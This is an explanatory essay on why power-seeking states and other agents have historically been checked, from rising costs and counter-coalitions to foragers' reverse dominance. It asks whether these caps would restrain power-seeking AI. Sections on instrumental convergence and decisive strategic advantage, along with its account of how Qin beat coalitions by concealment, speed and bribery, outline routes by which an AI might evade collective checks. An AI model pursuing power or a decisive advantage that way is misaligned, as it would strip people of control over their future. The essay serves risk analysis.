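# What has limited the expansion of power-seeking agents, and whether it would limit AI systems

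## Why growing power does not grow forever

States, companies and other actors that gain power can usually use it to gain more. A kingdom that conquers a province taxes it and drafts its young men, so it has a larger army for the next war. Historians and political scientists have long asked why this process has never left one ruler in control of everyone. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether the things that stopped emperors would also stop AI systems that seek power, if people build them.

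A *power-seeking agent* is an actor that tries to gain resources, control or freedom of action because these help with almost any goal. *Expansion* is growth in what such an agent holds, such as land, money, followers or computers. A *cap* is a mechanism that slows, stops or reverses expansion.

In *Growth and Expansion*, a chapter of *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) argued that expansion makes a state stronger and that strength lets it expand further. If that relationship were linear, one state would eventually rule a universal empire. But Gilpin argued that further expansion costs more and brings in less, so a state expands until the next gain costs as much as it is worth.

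The same question has come up among people who worry about AI. In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, one participant wanted to know whether any general theory explains why nobody has taken over the world. The essayist Gwern Branwen asked the equivalent about business: why has no company taken over the whole economy, when some firms are so much more efficient than others? (Gwern's own answer was that companies are bad at copying themselves.)

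Power has concentrated a great deal over time, though slowly, so the puzzle is easy to overstate. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro, in *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, against 193 in recent times. The first number is a guess, but the direction would be clear even if it were wrong by a factor of ten. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, describe the largest societies as growing in scale for five thousand years, and ask whether they will go on growing until one covers the globe. There were long reversals along the way. By their account, France had at least 29 independent polities at the end of the ninth century and 55 a century later. The limits on power have certainly delayed its concentration, but it is less clear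 how much more they have done.

### Why so many goals lead to power

Money is useful to both a missionary and an arms dealer, though they want very different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* generalizes this observation. It holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalized the idea mathematically, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

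Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a version of the argument that needs very few assumptions. An agent is choosing between two positions, A and B. Each position makes certain plans possible, and each plan gives certain odds of each outcome. A confers more power than B if it offers every set of odds that B offers and more. A is then at least as good as B for any goal, because it offers the same odds as B's best plan, and for some goals one of A's extra plans is better. So if we don't know the agent's goals and treat them as drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, the agent is more likely than not to choose A.

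In practice, seeking power usually means giving something else up, such as a quiet life, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. The prediction that an agent will seek power is sharper where near-absolute power is within reach, and much weaker where even the strongest can't hope for it and trying for it is dangerous. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo-3, similarly treats the thesis as conditional, in that capability and goal-directedness may make power-seeking useful to a system under some circumstances.

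Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it, let alone seek enough to disempower everyone else. Thorstad could use the money in a bank, but wouldn't rob one even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Very few people even find world domination appealing.

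That might partly explain the absence of world empires. *Why are there so few attempts at world domination?*, a post on Eli Dourado's blog, suggests that modern life may be too comfortable for people to gamble on conquest, and points out that the United States could have tried right after inventing the atomic bomb but chose not to. But expansion doesn't require anyone to want the whole world. Gilpin's states expand whenever it benefits them on balance, and enough of these expansions would still add up to world domination.

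Species expand without intending to. For example, a strain of bacteria that divides faster than its neighbours fills more of the dish. Calling a species power-seeking is therefore only an analogy, but a useful one, because some of the same limits apply to species and states.

### How a small edge compounds

Suppose two rivals start out equal, and one grows by 5% a year and the other by 6%. After one year the faster rival is 1.06/1.05 times as large as the slower one, a lead of slightly under 1%. This lead compounds, so after *t* years the ratio is (1.06/1.05)^*t*, which is about 1.6 after 50 years and about 6.7 after 200.

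This result depends entirely on the difference in growth rates. If both grew at 5%, a rival that started twice as large would still be twice as large two centuries later. Gilpin means a stronger kind of feedback, in which size brings economies of scale. If these economies raise the growth rate itself, the leader's rate rises from 6% to 7% and then 8%, and the gap widens much faster.

A state that outgrows each of its rivals can still be smaller than all of them combined. Suppose one state grows at 6% a year and ten others grow at 5%, all from equal starts. After 200 years the leader is 6.7 times as large as any of the others but has only 40% of the total. To match the ten combined, it would have to keep its one-percentage-point advantage for about 243 years. In that time the others could copy whatever produced the advantage, or the leader could come under a bad ruler. Dourado's post also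 suggests that economic and population growth may have enlarged the world faster than the technology for dominating it has improved.

So a state can be the strongest for a very long time without having a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opponents combined. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in a wiki on effective altruism, associates the term with complete world domination and adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the era. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

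A world is *unipolar* if it has one dominant actor and *multipolar* if it has several of comparable power. Writers on AI often use "unipolar outcome" in a stronger sense. For example, *outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* applies the term to an outcome in which a single nation gets a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI development might end, leaves open whether a world that starts out multipolar would stay that way.

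### How rising costs end the growth

Compounding stops when costs rise faster than size. Suppose every province of an empire pays 10 units of tax a year, and holding the empire together costs a tenth of the square of the number of provinces each year. The cost grows with the square because any two provinces might quarrel or conspire, and the number of pairs grows roughly as the square. With 10 provinces, the ruler collects 100 units and spends 10. With 50, the ruler collects 500 and spends 250. This leaves the largest possible surplus, because a fifty-first province would bring in 10 and add 10.1 to the costs.

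A ruler who weighs the gain from each conquest against its cost, as Gilpin's states do, stops at 50 provinces. A less careful ruler can keep expanding by spending the surplus from earlier conquests until the hundredth province, when total taxes and total costs both reach 1,000 and no surplus remains.

If the careless ruler puts the whole surplus into expansion, the empire follows the *logistic curve*, which also describes populations that fill up their habitat:

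dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x)

Here *x* is the empire's size as a fraction of its maximum, and *r* is its growth rate at the start. While *x* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *x* approaches 1, the bracket approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

An empire on this curve levels off and then stays the same size, which few real empires have done. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) therefore replaces the bracket with (1 − e^(αt)), where *t* is the number of years since the peak and α is the rate at which an administrative burden accumulates. The new bracket is positive before the peak, so the empire grows, and negative afterwards, so it shrinks. The burden in this equation grows with time, regardless of the empire's size.

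They fitted the curve to fourteen empires. For Britain, the fitted α was about 7% a year. Colonial Service staff grew at a similar rate, 5–7% a year, from roughly 1,000 officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because an equation of this form always ends in decline. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses of territory, and they left out Rome and the Ottomans because their histories don't suit a single rise and fall. Omitting Rome matters because its administration grew along with its territory and kept the empire on a long plateau, which suggests that good organisation can hold the cost curve down for centuries. Similarly, Turchin and Gavrilets found that across six historical empires, a tenfold rise in population went with only about one extra layer of administration.

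*A model for the emergence of geopolitical division* (Kuperman, 2010) simulated 400 equal square states on a grid, with neighbours fighting over territory. When chance alone decided each fight, one state ended up with the entire map. The number of states could only fall, because a state that had lost its last square could not come back and the model had no rebellions.

Kuperman then let strength depend on size. A larger area made a state stronger, but a longer border (or, in another version, a border further from the capital) weakened it at an accelerating rate. Strength now peaked at a critical size, and several states survived. They kept fighting and their borders kept shifting, but none conquered all the others.

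The number of surviving states depends on how harsh the penalty is. In the version with border length, halving the penalty leaves about a quarter as many states, and a small enough penalty leaves one. Costs that rise faster than size therefore limit expansion only if they overtake the gains before there is no territory left to take. In the tax example, a single careful ruler would have taken over a world of only 40 provinces.

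### Sorting the caps

Rising costs are one kind of cap among several, and three questions help to tell the kinds apart.

The limit on an agent's power can come from outside the agent or from inside it. In *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*, a fable about a wise king, people from neighbouring countries flock to join the kingdom. Each newcomer makes it safer from foreign armies but not from its own nobles, one of whom poisons the king's sandwich. In practice, external and internal limits can reinforce each other. Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany provoked their rivals into acting together, as Roman and colleagues point out, and this opposition made it harder to hold what they had already taken.

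Some limits on a growing power work only if its opponents foresee the danger. An alliance against it forms only if the members notice the threat in time, so a power that grows quickly or hides its strength may escape this limit. Other limits, such as the way distance weakens an army, do not depend on anyone noticing the threat.

A limit on the total power available to all agents does not necessarily limit one agent's share. For example, a fixed supply of farmland limits how much food farmers can grow in total, but it doesn't stop one landlord from owning all the land.

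| Cap | Outside or inside | Needs foresight | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions of rivals | Outside | Yes | One agent's share |
| Costs of distance and delegation | Inside | No | One agent's share |
| Predators and parasites | Outside | No | One agent's share |
| Finite resources | Outside | No | The total |

### When a cap carries over to AI

A limit on power applies to AI systems only if the conditions that made it work still hold. Carneiro's comparison of Amazonia with the coast of Peru shows that a long record of success is not enough.

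Villages in both Amazonia and Peru fought wars. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move to another stretch of forest and grow manioc about as well there, so the victors gained no subjects. The Peruvian villages lay in narrow river valleys, shut in by desert, mountains and sea. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit, and the winners built chiefdoms and eventually states. Open land had limited conquest in Amazonia, but someone who had watched only that region for a thousand years might have concluded that villages are unable to conquer one another.

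According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom holds that many of the factors that keep humans from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage would not apply to AI systems. One of these factors is caution about large bets. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing everything would hurt far more than doubling it would help. An AI system that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent to that toss, and would accept it at odds slightly better than even. Developers may never build a system with such preferences. But the caution that has restrained human rulers comes from how humans value gains and losses, and an AI system would have it only if its training happened to produce it.

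## How the weak combine against the strong

Weaker actors can limit the power of the strongest by combining against it in a *counter-coalition*. Suppose four kingdoms have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can beat any one of the others, but the three weaker kingdoms have a combined strength of 12, so they can beat it if they fight together.

Several things have to go right before that happens. The strongest kingdom has to threaten the other three, and they have to recognise the threat while their combined strength is still greater. They have to agree on who will send troops and who will pay, and then move at about the same time, because a kingdom that marches alone loses. Each also has to expect a tolerable life after the victory, when the ally of strength 5 will be the strongest kingdom left.

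### Opposing, joining and waiting

Political scientists call opposition to the strongest state *balancing*. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) distinguishes external balancing, which means making alliances, from internal balancing, which means building up one's own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions.

A threatened state can also join the strongest actor, out of fear or for a share of the spoils (*bandwagoning*), or leave others to oppose that actor (*buck-passing*). On the plain, the kingdom of strength 3 might open its gates to the invader if its king could keep the throne. The kingdom of strength 4 might stay at home and let the other two fight if it lies behind a mountain range.

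Balancing in this sense means opposing a potential *hegemon*, an actor that controls the foreign policy of most others in its system. Kaufman and colleagues stress this because the state a king fears most is often a medium-sized neighbour. If the 4 allies with the 10 because it fears the 5, it is bandwagoning, even if its king thinks of this as self-defence. The alliance brings the 10 closer to ruling the plain.

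The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that balancing recurs wherever independent states have to look after their own security. Each state wants to survive, and the strongest state is the most able to end the others' independence, so they have a reason to side against it even if none of them values a balance of power for its own sake. Waltz wrote that "hegemony leads to balance" and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", but Kaufman and colleagues dispute this historical claim.

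### Why each would rather others paid

The economist Mancur Olson supplied the main theoretical reason to doubt that the weak will combine effectively. If a coalition stops the strongest kingdom, every other kingdom on the plain keeps its independence, including one that sent no troops. Resistance is therefore a *collective good*, meaning one that is hard to withhold from those who didn't help provide it. This creates a *collective action problem*, in which each kingdom would rather leave the fighting to the others, so together they may resist too little or too late, even though all of them would gain from resisting.

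Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) illustrated it in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* with two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. To see how their argument works with made-up numbers, suppose a unit of defence costs 1, and the *n*th unit is worth 12/*n* to Big Atlantis and 6/*n* to Little Atlantis. On its own, Big Atlantis would buy 12 units, because the thirteenth would be worth less than it cost. Little Atlantis would buy 6.

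Once they are allies, each benefits from whatever the other buys. Big Atlantis still wants 12 units in total. After it buys them, a 13th would be worth only 6/13 to Little Atlantis, less than its price, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. The alliance ends up with 12 units, and Big Atlantis pays for all of them. But the *n*th unit is worth 18/*n* to the two together, so they would do best with 18.

The real North Atlantic alliance leaned the same way, though less sharply. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, against 3.7% for Belgium, 3.3% for Denmark and 1.7% for Luxembourg, all of them much nearer to the Soviet army. (Portugal, a small member that was fighting colonial wars in Africa, spent 7.7%.)

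Olson and Zeckhauser made an exception for all-out war and times of extreme danger. A country in that position wants all the defence it can get, so it doesn't reduce its own effort when an ally contributes more. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while the United States added more and more strength to the alliance.

The exception is of limited help to a counter-coalition, because it implies that free-riding is worst while the danger still looks moderate, which is also when the strongest actor would be easiest to stop. By the time everyone is frightened enough to contribute fully, the strongest actor may have absorbed two of the potential members.

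Some states have better reasons than others to let someone else resist a rising power. A neighbour is the most likely next victim and can fight from its own fortresses, while a distant state has to pay to move an army. A very weak state's contribution to the coalition is unlikely to decide the outcome, so it may as well make terms with the rising power. Kaufman and colleagues expect states of middling strength to hedge by cooperating with the potential hegemon while quietly encouraging others to resist it.

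Weaker states may also not know whom to resist. If several strong states want to dominate, an alliance that brings down one may make it easier for another to succeed. This is a particular danger when a new power challenges an old hegemon, because states that have suffered under the hegemon will welcome the help.

Allies can also make the opposite mistake to buck-passing, which Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, call *chain-ganging*. States bind themselves so tightly to their allies that one reckless member drags the rest into a war. In their account, which mistake states make depends on whether their leaders believe that attack or defence has the advantage. Leaders who expect attackers to win quickly think it foolish to wait, because an ally could fall before help arrives. If they think defenders can hold out for years, they are tempted to leave the early fighting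 to others.

### Who can be trusted after the victory

Even a coalition whose members all contribute their share can fail because they fear one another. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this fear in a group, such as a junta, whose members cannot make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power. Under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the power can eliminate everyone else. The survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member wants to survive in a group whose other members are as weak as possible.

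The same rule then applies to the survivors, and a subgroup of them may eliminate the others. Sensible members will therefore refuse to join a winning coalition that would later turn on them. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group within it is both strong enough to eliminate the rest and self-enforcing itself. The definition refers to itself, but one can apply it by starting with the smallest groups.

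A single actor is self-enforcing because there is nobody left to eliminate. A pair is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger has more than half of the power and can remove the weaker. Three actors are self-enforcing if none of them has more power than the other two combined. Any two of them could remove the third, but the weaker of the two won't agree to it, because it would then be left with a stronger partner who could remove it.

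A larger group stays together if it contains no subgroup that has a majority and is self-enforcing. If several subgroups meet both conditions, the one with the least total power survives, because its members get bigger shares.

The four kingdoms have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, for a total of 22, so a majority needs more than 11. The three weaker kingdoms have 12 together. They can remove the strongest, and none of them could then overpower the other two. The strongest kingdom could try to win over the one with strength 5, but that ally would be its next victim. Adding the kingdom with strength 4 to their alliance would not help, since 10 is more than 4 and 5 combined. The alliance of the three weaker kingdoms is therefore the only stable one.

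If the strengths are instead 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker kingdoms have 13 of the total 23, which is again enough to remove the strongest. But the kingdom with 7 could then remove the other two, which have only 6 between them, so they refuse to join it. The kingdoms with 4, 7 and 10 are stable as a trio, because 10 is less than 4 plus 7. They have a large majority, and they remove the kingdom with 2. The strongest kingdom survives and the weakest disappears, even though the three weaker kingdoms had a bigger margin over the strongest than in the first example.

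A counter-coalition thus needs enough strength to win and a stable outcome afterward, and more strength can even hurt it. If the 5 in the first example grows to 8, the coalition against the 10 has 15 instead of 12. But the 8 is now a potential threat to the 3 and the 4, and under the rule the 3, the 8 and the 10 combine to remove the 4 instead.

By the same reasoning, when actors have nearly equal power and the majority rules, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A group of four shrinks to three, because three members form a majority and are stable once they have purged the fourth. Groups of five and six also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable only because a purge would take at least four members, and any winning group of four, five or six would itself be unstable, so the plotters would have to fear one another.

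The model assumes that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is, and that the losers' power vanishes with them. These assumptions don't always hold in real wars. The winners often take the losers' land, and whether their coalition stays stable can depend on how they divide it. If the kingdoms with power 3, 4 and 5 split the defeated kingdom's 10 equally, each gains about 3.3 and the trio is still stable. If the strongest takes all of it, it has 15 against the other two's combined 7. Kaufman and colleagues describe a system of compensation by which great powers have kept their relative positions while expanding, and a peace settlement that shares out the gains can do the same for a victorious coalition.

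### How foragers restrain a would-be chief

States have to assemble a new coalition for each threat, but bands of nomadic hunter-gatherers, usually a few dozen people, seem to keep one permanently ready. The anthropologist Boehm (1999) argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that these bands have no rulers, even though plenty of their members would like to rule, because the others unite to keep such people down. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the group dominates the individuals who would otherwise dominate it.

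The weak usually begin with mockery. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief". When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they showed him that they found it funny. If ridicule fails, a band may ignore the man's orders, stop speaking to him, replace him as leader or move away without him.

The last resort is to kill him. A !Kung man named /Twi had killed three people when the community ambushed him in daylight and fatally wounded him. All the men shot poisoned arrows into him as he lay dying, and after his death the women and men stabbed the body with spears.

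The first person to oppose a killer risks his own life, and whoever kills the man risks revenge from his family. The stabbing reduced the second risk, because if everyone has struck him, there is no particular person to take revenge on. Other bands dealt with the risk of revenge by choosing a close relative of the offender to carry out the execution. Starting with ridicule also helps, because it carries little risk and stops many upstarts before they become dangerous to oppose.

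Language makes the threat easier to recognise. People soon gossip about a bully who picks on others one at a time, out of sight of the rest. Chimpanzees don't have this protection. At Gombe in Tanzania, a female named Passion and her adult daughter seized and ate perhaps nearly a dozen of other mothers' infants. They could hardly have done so with a high-ranking male present, and some of the mothers tried to enlist males afterwards. But the males behaved as if they didn't know what was wrong, because chimpanzees can't describe an earlier attack.

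According to Boehm, weapons made the coalition far stronger. Several male chimpanzees may need to attack a stranger for ten to twenty minutes to kill him, whereas a hunter with a spear or a poisoned arrow can kill a much stronger man from a distance or while he sleeps. If almost anyone can kill anyone, physical strength matters less and no man can overpower the rest of the band. The aftermath of killing a tyrant is also safer, because the neighbours of a man who helped could kill him too. Boehm estimates that weapons could have had this effect on human politics by 500,000 years ago, but he infers that date largely from changes in human teeth and bodies.

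The evidence from living and recent foragers is better, but Boehm admits it is still thin. He went through scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports, and picked the richest accounts instead of drawing a sample. Many of the reported executions probably come from stories the bands told about their past rather than from anthropologists' observations. Boehm found executions on three continents. He plausibly suspects that colonial rule suppressed others, but missing reports can't count in favour of the theory.

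One awkward case comes from Greenland, where a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly and the frightened people around him treated him with great respect. The explorers who reported this left before anyone had stopped him. Boehm supposes that somebody eventually did, or that Greenland was an exception. If every surviving tyrant counts as one whom the band has not killed yet, hardly any observation could refute the theory. The reports establish that bands can bring down a dominant man, but they don't show how often bands fail.

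Even where the coalition worked, it protected some people more than others. Many men who would not take orders from a neighbour gave orders to their wives and children. Some foragers who settled down and stored food, such as the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast of North America, came to have social classes and powerful chiefs. Settling may have mattered for the same reason as in Carneiro's Peruvian valleys, because people can't easily walk away from a bully if they would lose a house and a winter's food. But the nearby Tolowa also lived in permanent villages and stored food, and they kept their leaders weak.

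### What a counter-coalition needs

Kings and hunters can both stop the strongest among them, but only under fairly demanding conditions.

- No actor is stronger than all the rest combined. If the strongest kingdom on the plain had a strength of 13, it could ignore the 3, the 4 and the 5 whatever they agreed among themselves.

- The others can see it growing. A conquered province is hard to hide, but a secret weapon or a secret treaty may not be.

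- They have time to act. *Response time* is how long rivals need to notice a growing threat and act against it. If the 10 grows by 6% a year and the others by 5%, it takes about 19 years to match their combined strength. If it doubles every year while they stand still, it takes about three months, which is less than many governments need to negotiate a treaty.

- The members can trust each other after they win. Either their strengths have to keep them in check, as with 3, 4 and 5, or they need promises that hold. With the strengths 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weaker three could remove the strongest if the 7 had some way to bind itself not to turn on the others. Ancient republics sometimes formed lasting confederations for defence, though each member still had a reason to let the others pay.

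- The strongest has no better offer to make. Expanding powers have often divided their opponents by rewarding those who stayed neutral or changed sides, and binding promises would make such offers more attractive. In the coalition of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest member gets a quarter of the spoils. The 10 could offer it 30%, but the 3 has no reason to believe the offer, because the 10 could eliminate it as soon as the others were gone. If the 10 could bind itself to pay, the 3 would do better to accept, and the other two would face a combined strength of 13 with only 9 of their own.

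## How often coalitions have stopped a dominant state

The most famous successful counter-coalitions formed in Europe. The Habsburgs in the sixteenth century, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars all faced alliances of other great powers, and none kept control of the continent.

In *Hegemonic Threats and Great-Power Balancing in Europe* (2005), the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson looked for a pattern in such cases from 1495 to 1999. They found that great powers tended to ally against the strongest state when it held at least a third of all the great powers' military capabilities, but not when it held less.

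A threshold of a third leaves the other states some time, because together they are still twice as strong as the leader. If the leader grew at 6% a year and the others at 5%, it would take the leader another 73 years to match them. Europe's great powers could wait as long as they did partly because armies and populations grew slowly.

A count of coalitions can miss cases where balancing succeeded. Levy has argued elsewhere that the prospect of a coalition sometimes deters an ambitious state from expanding. When that happens, no coalition appears in the data. Deterrence may therefore explain some of the quiet decades below the threshold.

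### Why leading sea powers met less resistance

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared Europe's dominant land powers with the leading naval power of each period. Great powers formed coalitions against the leading sea power much less often. As naval power became more concentrated, these coalitions became rarer and smaller, and great powers were more likely to ally with the leader than against it.

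An extract in American Power's *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) gives their explanation. A navy alone can't occupy a country and depose its government, as a large army can. The leading sea powers (the Netherlands in the seventeenth century, then Britain, then the United States) also cared more about markets than about taking territory from other great powers. A minister in Vienna might resent British terms of trade, but he didn't expect a British invasion, and he might well want British money and ships for use against France.

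On this view, it isn't surprising that no great-power coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, even though its lead was larger than any previous state's. Many scholars had found this puzzling because they expected a coalition to form against any leading state, as one did against Louis XIV.

Levy and Thompson's explanation covers only threats to other great powers. Britain conquered most of India, so sea powers don't always limit themselves to trade. States might also leave a sea power alone because it is hard to invade, as Britain and the United States are, and a coalition that can't reach its target has little point. Levy and Thompson's explanation better accounts for the frequent alliances with the leading sea power, since states that asked Britain for help against a neighbour presumably feared the neighbour more. But some of them may just have wanted to be on the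 winning side.

A state can gain a very large share of the world's wealth and control the main trade routes without provoking the kind of coalition that a large army provokes. The coalitions in the European record formed against states that looked likely to invade.

### The record outside Europe

Almost all the evidence for balance-of-power theory came from modern Europe until Kaufman and colleagues collected eight case studies from elsewhere. These include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, northern India before 232 BCE, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues report that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

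That result alone would have refuted the theory, so they also checked whether weaker states had at least tried to balance, in case something outside the theory had made their efforts fail.

The result depends on how complete a state's control must be to count as dominance. Kaufman and colleagues require only that it dominate most of the system. Rome qualifies, although it never ruled the Picts of Scotland, most of the German tribes or the Parthian Empire to its east. Balance-of-power theory would hold under a stricter definition, but only because no empire in history would meet it.

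Weaker states sometimes seem to have accepted another state's dominance. Korea and Vietnam acknowledged Ming China's superiority, and the system remained stable for centuries. In the chapter on East Asia, David Kang attributes this to China's size, to trade, and to the influence of Chinese identity. Collective action problems can't explain every failure to form a coalition if some potential members didn't want one.

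Geography had inconsistent effects on expansion. The Aegean Sea and the Hellespont hindered Persia's advance into Greece, whereas Rome used the whole Mediterranean as a transport route. Mountains may have kept the Greeks divided, but they didn't stop the Medes from uniting Iran.

The ability to govern seems to have mattered more, because conquests add little to an empire's strength unless it can tax and conscript the people it conquers. If it can, a coalition that fails to stop it once faces a harder task the next time.

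Eight systems are a small, non-random sample. Empires leave archives and inscriptions recording their victories, so systems that ended in an empire may be easier to study than ones that stayed divided. Still, a few clear failures are enough to weaken the claim being tested, which was that balance is the normal state everywhere.

*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviews four books on the subject and concludes that they give strong grounds for rejecting that claim. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon adds that a weaker version might survive, which says that rivalry pushes states to balance but does not predict that the system as a whole ends up balanced. This version fits the evidence, but it gives much less reason to count on coalitions to prevent a takeover.

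### How Qin defeated six rivals

For more than three centuries, the balance of power seemed to hold in ancient China. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each became strong enough to threaten the other states, but failed to dominate them. An alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BCE. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BCE, overreached, and fell to a neighbouring state in 473 BCE. In 360 BCE, China's history offered at least as much evidence for the balance of power as Europe's did in 1900.

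Then Qin, a state on the western edge that had recently lost a good deal of land to Wei, conquered all the other states by 221 BCE. Hui explains how in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*.

Qin began with reforms at home. From 356 BCE it removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit, with a chain of command from the court down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. It rewarded soldiers who won battles with land and servants, and punished deserters with torture or death. Other states, especially Wei, had tried many of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars involving a great power in the three centuries before the reforms, and 51 of the 95 after them.

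Qin's neighbours discussed an alliance from the 330s onwards but kept fighting one another, and 27 of those 95 wars were among the six states that Qin later conquered. Qin started 51 wars, won 47 of them, and faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

The six states were slow to see which rival was the most dangerous. Qi was the leading power for decades while Qin grew, and Qin caught up only in 288 BCE. Qin then helped make Qi the target of the demand for an alliance, and a coalition crushed Qi in 284. Balancing had stopped Qi, but it had also removed the state best placed to resist Qin.

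Qin was also very good at breaking up alliances. In 312 BCE, Qi and Chu were allied, and each was stronger than Qin. The king of Qin offered Chu 600 *li* (a *li* is about half a kilometre) of territory to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The king of Chu was furious and attacked Qin twice. He lost both times, and Qi did not help him.

Qin also used bribery to weaken its opponents. Zhao held off a Qin invasion for two years, until Qin paid officials at Zhao's court to have Zhao's best general dismissed. Qin crushed Zhao's army in 260 BCE, and by 257 it held about half the territory in the system. Even so, in 247 an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification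 became more or less inevitable only after this.

Defeated states rarely recovered, because Qin killed captured soldiers in huge numbers. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up land without a fight. Qin had expanded gradually for a century, but in 236 BCE it switched to rapid conquest, because its strategist Li Si feared that moving slowly would give the other states time to form another alliance. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six rival states, one at a time.

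Some of the stories may be embellished, since the compilers of old chronicles liked tales of clever tricks. The figures on wars and alliances depend less on such details. They show that the coalition against Qin had a century to act and, for most of that time, enough combined strength to win. It failed because its members kept choosing smaller gains elsewhere and because Qin repeatedly found people to bribe.

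### Why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded

No state conquered early modern Europe the way Qin conquered China, partly because Europe's strongest states were badly run. France and the Habsburgs hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold public offices to pay for their wars. Hui calls these *self-weakening expedients*, because they raised an army quickly but left the state poorer and less able to govern. Unpaid troops mutinied, and rulers could rarely hold what they conquered. The historian Paul Kennedy compared the two rivals to "punch-drunk boxers". If Hui is right, some of the European victories credited to coalitions were really due to the dominant state's bankruptcy.

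The French Revolution removed many of these weaknesses. France introduced mass conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, much as Qin had done, and then defeated one coalition after another. Britain opposed France in all the wars below.

| Years | Main continental opponents | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Spain | France took the Low Countries and the Rhineland, and the allies made peace separately |
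| 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia | Russia withdrew, and France beat Austria at Marengo and Hohenlinden |
| 1805 | Austria, Russia | France won at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia | France won at Jena and Friedland |
| 1809 | Austria | France won at Wagram |
| 1813–15 | Russia, Prussia, Austria | The coalition held together and won |

Scholars disagree about how hard other states tried to stop Napoleon before 1813. Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, drawing on the historian Paul Schroeder, argued that they mostly failed to balance against him. Napoleon offered rewards to states that stayed out of coalitions against him and threatened those that joined, so they avoided the conflict, made deals or took his side.

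Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that most states that left British-led coalitions stopped fighting because they had lost. Of the ten departures Whiteneck lists, seven followed a defeat, an invasion or an occupation, and one followed a threat of invasion. The other two had mainly political causes: a quarrel over Poland and the erratic decisions of Tsar Paul of Russia.

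The list doesn't count the times when a state stayed out of a coalition. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years, during which France defeated Austria three times. When Prussia fought in 1806, Austria was too weakened to help. Prussia had reasons for caution, including an old-fashioned army and an empty treasury, but to Austria its neutrality must have looked a lot like buck-passing.

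Whiteneck uses a simple game to explain when a state such as Austria would join a coalition against France. France can either reward Austria for staying out or threaten to punish it for joining. Each side ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and France always does better by threatening. If Britain gives little real help, a threatened Austria ranks staying out at 2 and joining at 1, so it stays out. If Britain commits money, ships and troops, staying out falls to 1 and joining rises to 4, so Austria joins. Whiteneck chose the rankings to fit the argument, so the game can't confirm it, but it shows how one committed member can change what the others find sensible, even if the aggressor's strength and threats stay the same.

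Britain showed that commitment more visibly from 1808, when it began a long land campaign in Spain and Portugal. Napoleon then lost most of an army on the march to Moscow in 1812. Prussia and Austria changed sides the following year, and the coalition reached Paris in 1814. In the Treaty of Chaumont that March, its four main members promised not to make a separate peace. They were still allied when Napoleon returned from exile in 1815, and they beat him again.

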